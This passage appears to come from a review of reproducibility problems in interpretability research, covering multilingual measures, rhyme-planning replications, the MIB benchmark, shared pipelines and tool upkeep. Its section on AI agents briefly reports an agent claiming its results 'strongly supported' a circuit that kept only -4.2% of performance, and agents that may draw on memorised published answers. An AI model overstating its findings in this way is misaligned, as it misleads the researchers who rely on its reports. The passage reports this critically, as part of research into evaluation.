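Conclusions about multilingual models have had similar problems. Researchers had developed four measures of how far a model uses shared representations for different languages, largely testing them on one or two model families at a time. Holmström and colleagues applied all four to their 21 base models from five families. A model that shares more across languages should be better at transferring what it learned on English tasks to other languages, so they compared each measure with how well the models did this.

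The table shows two of the measures for one model from each family. $\lambda$ is the share of tokens that look more typical of another language than of their own. ILO (interlingual local overlap) measures how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Higher scores on either measure mean more sharing.

| Model | $\lambda$ | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
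| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The multilingual XGLM shares no more across languages, as measured by $\lambda$, than OPT, which Meta trained almost entirely on English. Yet XGLM transfers nearly as well as BLOOM. $\lambda$ uses only the directions that account for 98% of the variation in the activations. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two directions account for that much at some layers, and most of the information about which language a text is in lies outside them. $\lambda$ can therefore make languages look more mixed than they are.

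ILO was the only one of the four measures still associated with transfer after controlling for model size, family and task. Its rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.90. A study using $\lambda$ on BLOOM alone would not have revealed the problem with XGLM.

### A result from a private model

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Replacing them with another word's features changed the rhyme only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a word at that point made the next line end with it 70% of the time.

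Jacopin tested this on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six publicly available transcoders and one consumer graphics card. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked at only one position, as in Anthropic's experiment. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and intervening at the line break did not change the rhyme. When Gemma 2 2B wrote the whole line, with features from one of the transcoders, the injected word became the line's first word in 703 of 720 attempts. Only 38 lines ended on the new rhyme, compared with 21 of 720 without the intervention, and most of the increase came from lines that ended on the injected word itself.

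Faulty transcoders could explain this, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which needs no transcoder. He replaced Gemma's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could be due to chance.

At least three explanations are possible. Small models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it, while larger ones plan ahead. Jacopin cites a study by Hanna and Ameisen that found stronger signs of planning in larger Qwen3 models. Small models may also plan in a way that these experiments miss. Or the original result may depend on details that Anthropic did not report, such as the intervention strength. In Jacopin's tests, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and changing one injected feature increased the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to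 33,860 times.

Outside researchers could rule out some of these explanations by repeating the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic has not released the model or its transcoder. When a result from a private model does not appear in open models, researchers cannot easily tell whether it was wrong or specific to that model.

### A benchmark for interpretability methods

Studies often disagree because they use different prompts and scoring methods. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardizes both. Its four tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Every prompt comes with fixed altered versions to patch from. Some test data is private, and the private data for the indirect-object task uses names that do not appear in the public data, so a method cannot score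 well just by fitting the public examples.

One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. If $m$ is the logit difference, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit $C$ recovers is:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. Researchers usually choose a circuit's size themselves, which can make one method look better than another. MIB instead tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures the average distance of $f$ from 1. A score of 0 is best. On the indirect-object task, the scores included:

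| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Estimate effects from gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Compare vectors without patching | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A researcher who tested only GPT-2 would have chosen to patch each connection separately. On Qwen that method did much worse than the faster estimate, although Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. Comparing vectors clearly beat random choice on GPT-2 but did worse than random choice on Gemma and Llama.

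The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular step of its reasoning. For 17 + 25, that step might be the carried 1. If a researcher replaces it with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. On the easier science questions with Gemma-2 2B, a method that learns directions in the activations scored 88% at locating the model's answer, averaged over layers. Choosing among the individual numbers in the activations scored 82%, and choosing among sparse autoencoder features scored 70%. This counts against the common assumption that those features are better units of analysis, at least for this kind of task.

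*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of opening a benchmark to competing teams. One team used two methods to achieve significant gains in locating reasoning steps. The leaderboard remains open.

### Experiments as shareable pipelines

Bayat Makou and colleagues built Murano, the software behind their replications, to make whole experiments easier to share. A researcher lists steps such as loading prompts, recording activations, patching heads and scoring the output. Each step declares its inputs and outputs, and the program checks that the inputs exist before running the step. Murano also gives model parts standard addresses, such as `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` for the queries of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token.

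The indirect-object experiment took 17 statements in Murano and 35 with NNsight alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that statement counts do not measure ease of use or reproducibility. A shared pipeline makes the order of steps and most settings explicit, which would have exposed the use of 20 examples that Bai and colleagues found had gone unreported. But Murano cannot save every kind of result, and it relies on nnterp and NNsight to access the model, so errors in those libraries can affect its results without warning.

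### Scoring AI agents against published findings

AI agents now carry out interpretability experiments, and researchers often test them by checking whether they reproduce published results. Haklay and colleagues told an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 which heads and MLPs belonged to six known circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. A second model compared the agent's explanations with the published ones, and the agent appeared competitive with human experts.

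They found several reasons to distrust that score. When they asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number with their roles, so it must have learned them in training. It could also guess a plausible account of another circuit. The published answers are also sometimes doubtful, so an agent can lose marks for an accurate report. Tigges and colleagues had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 examples from the Pile it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

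Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to see how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent therefore used the evidence, though it may also have used its memory. Comparing final answers also doesn't show how an agent reached them. The agent designed its own prompts to test its ideas, but scored about the same as a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once.

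One proposed test of an explanation doesn't need a published grouping of heads to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. The test agreed strongly with the published groupings for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 (a rank correlation of 0.74) but almost not at all for the one in Pythia-160M (0.03), so it cannot yet replace expert judgement.

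*Mechanist* (2026) gave AI systems only the claim to test from each of 16 recent papers, not the paper itself or its code. This stops a system from copying the method, but the system may still remember a paper that was in its training data. Bai and colleagues saw a possible case of this in an agent's study of indirect objects. The agent concluded that its results "strongly supported" the circuit, even though the circuit alone had kept −4.2% of the model's performance.

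### Are the models too small?

Most of this evidence comes from models far weaker than those people use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from the review by Ferrando and colleagues and recorded the MMLU score of the largest open model in each. That score was below 40% in 60.6% of the papers since February 2023. Using the largest model overstates how capable the studied models are, because most of the work in many papers is on smaller ones. The team estimated missing scores from similar models.

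That review dates from 2024, so its count doesn't cover newer work. Three recent studies suggest that the gap in size remains, though they are examples rather than a new count. The largest model has 8 billion parameters in MIB, 2.6 billion in Jacopin's study and 14 billion in Holmström and colleagues' study. These sizes also understate the progress in capability, because small models have improved greatly. Llama-3.1 8B answers 79% of MIB's harder science questions correctly, compared with 3% for GPT-2 Small.

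Small models take little enough compute to allow thorough checks, such as Jacopin's 8,640 generated lines on one graphics card. They also allow controls that would be impractical at larger sizes, such as the ten training runs per size in *PolyPythias*, and let researchers compare a fast method with an exact one. For example, Mueller and colleagues could patch every connection separately in GPT-2 Small, but not in Gemma-2 2B.

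A small model is reasonable for testing a method or studying something the model does well, such as copying repeated text. Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits for simple tasks across Pythia sizes. But GPT-2 Small scores 10% or less on every MIB task except identifying indirect objects, so studying it reveals almost nothing about how models answer science questions. Mueller and colleagues add that it may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models even on tasks that both can do. Claims about planning or complex reasoning need tests on models that clearly have those abilities.

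### Who keeps the tools working?

Reproducing a result a few years later also depends on someone maintaining the software. TransformerLens is widely used but has depended on very few people. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, used Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects, to ask for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. A supporter wrote that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and Redwood Research.

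Nanda, who was no longer much involved in the library by then, had suggested that Meyer apply and had paid for the first two months. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of 2025. Larson has since taken over and released version 3.0. The project's budget was very small for software that so many studies relied on, and the money came from a handful of donors.

Small libraries depend on one another, so a change in nnterp, NNsight or Hugging Face's code can break an experiment written in Murano. Wide use of one library also makes replications less independent, because two teams using the same version may get the same result because of the same bug.

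### How people learn the field

TransformerLens comes with a beginner's guide and a demo notebook on induction heads. Nanda's *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* explains Olsson and colleagues' paper to people who have not read it. Bau Lab, a university research group, offers an interactive demonstration of induction heads. Callum McDougall, who helped create the ARENA training course for AI safety researchers, wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been invaluable in building it.

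This testimony comes from people who made and used the tools, and it doesn't measure how many researchers the tools brought into the field. Still, the induction head replications show that people outside the big companies could do useful work with open models. Lieberum, for example, was a student using borrowed computing power.

Teaching may also have narrowed what people study. Beginners learn on GPT-2 Small, induction heads and the indirect-object task, and often keep studying them, partly because they can compare their results with published answers. Mueller and colleagues worry that repeatedly studying the same tasks leads researchers to improve methods that work only on those tasks, so their benchmark, MIB, includes multiple-choice and science questions, which interpretability researchers had hardly studied.
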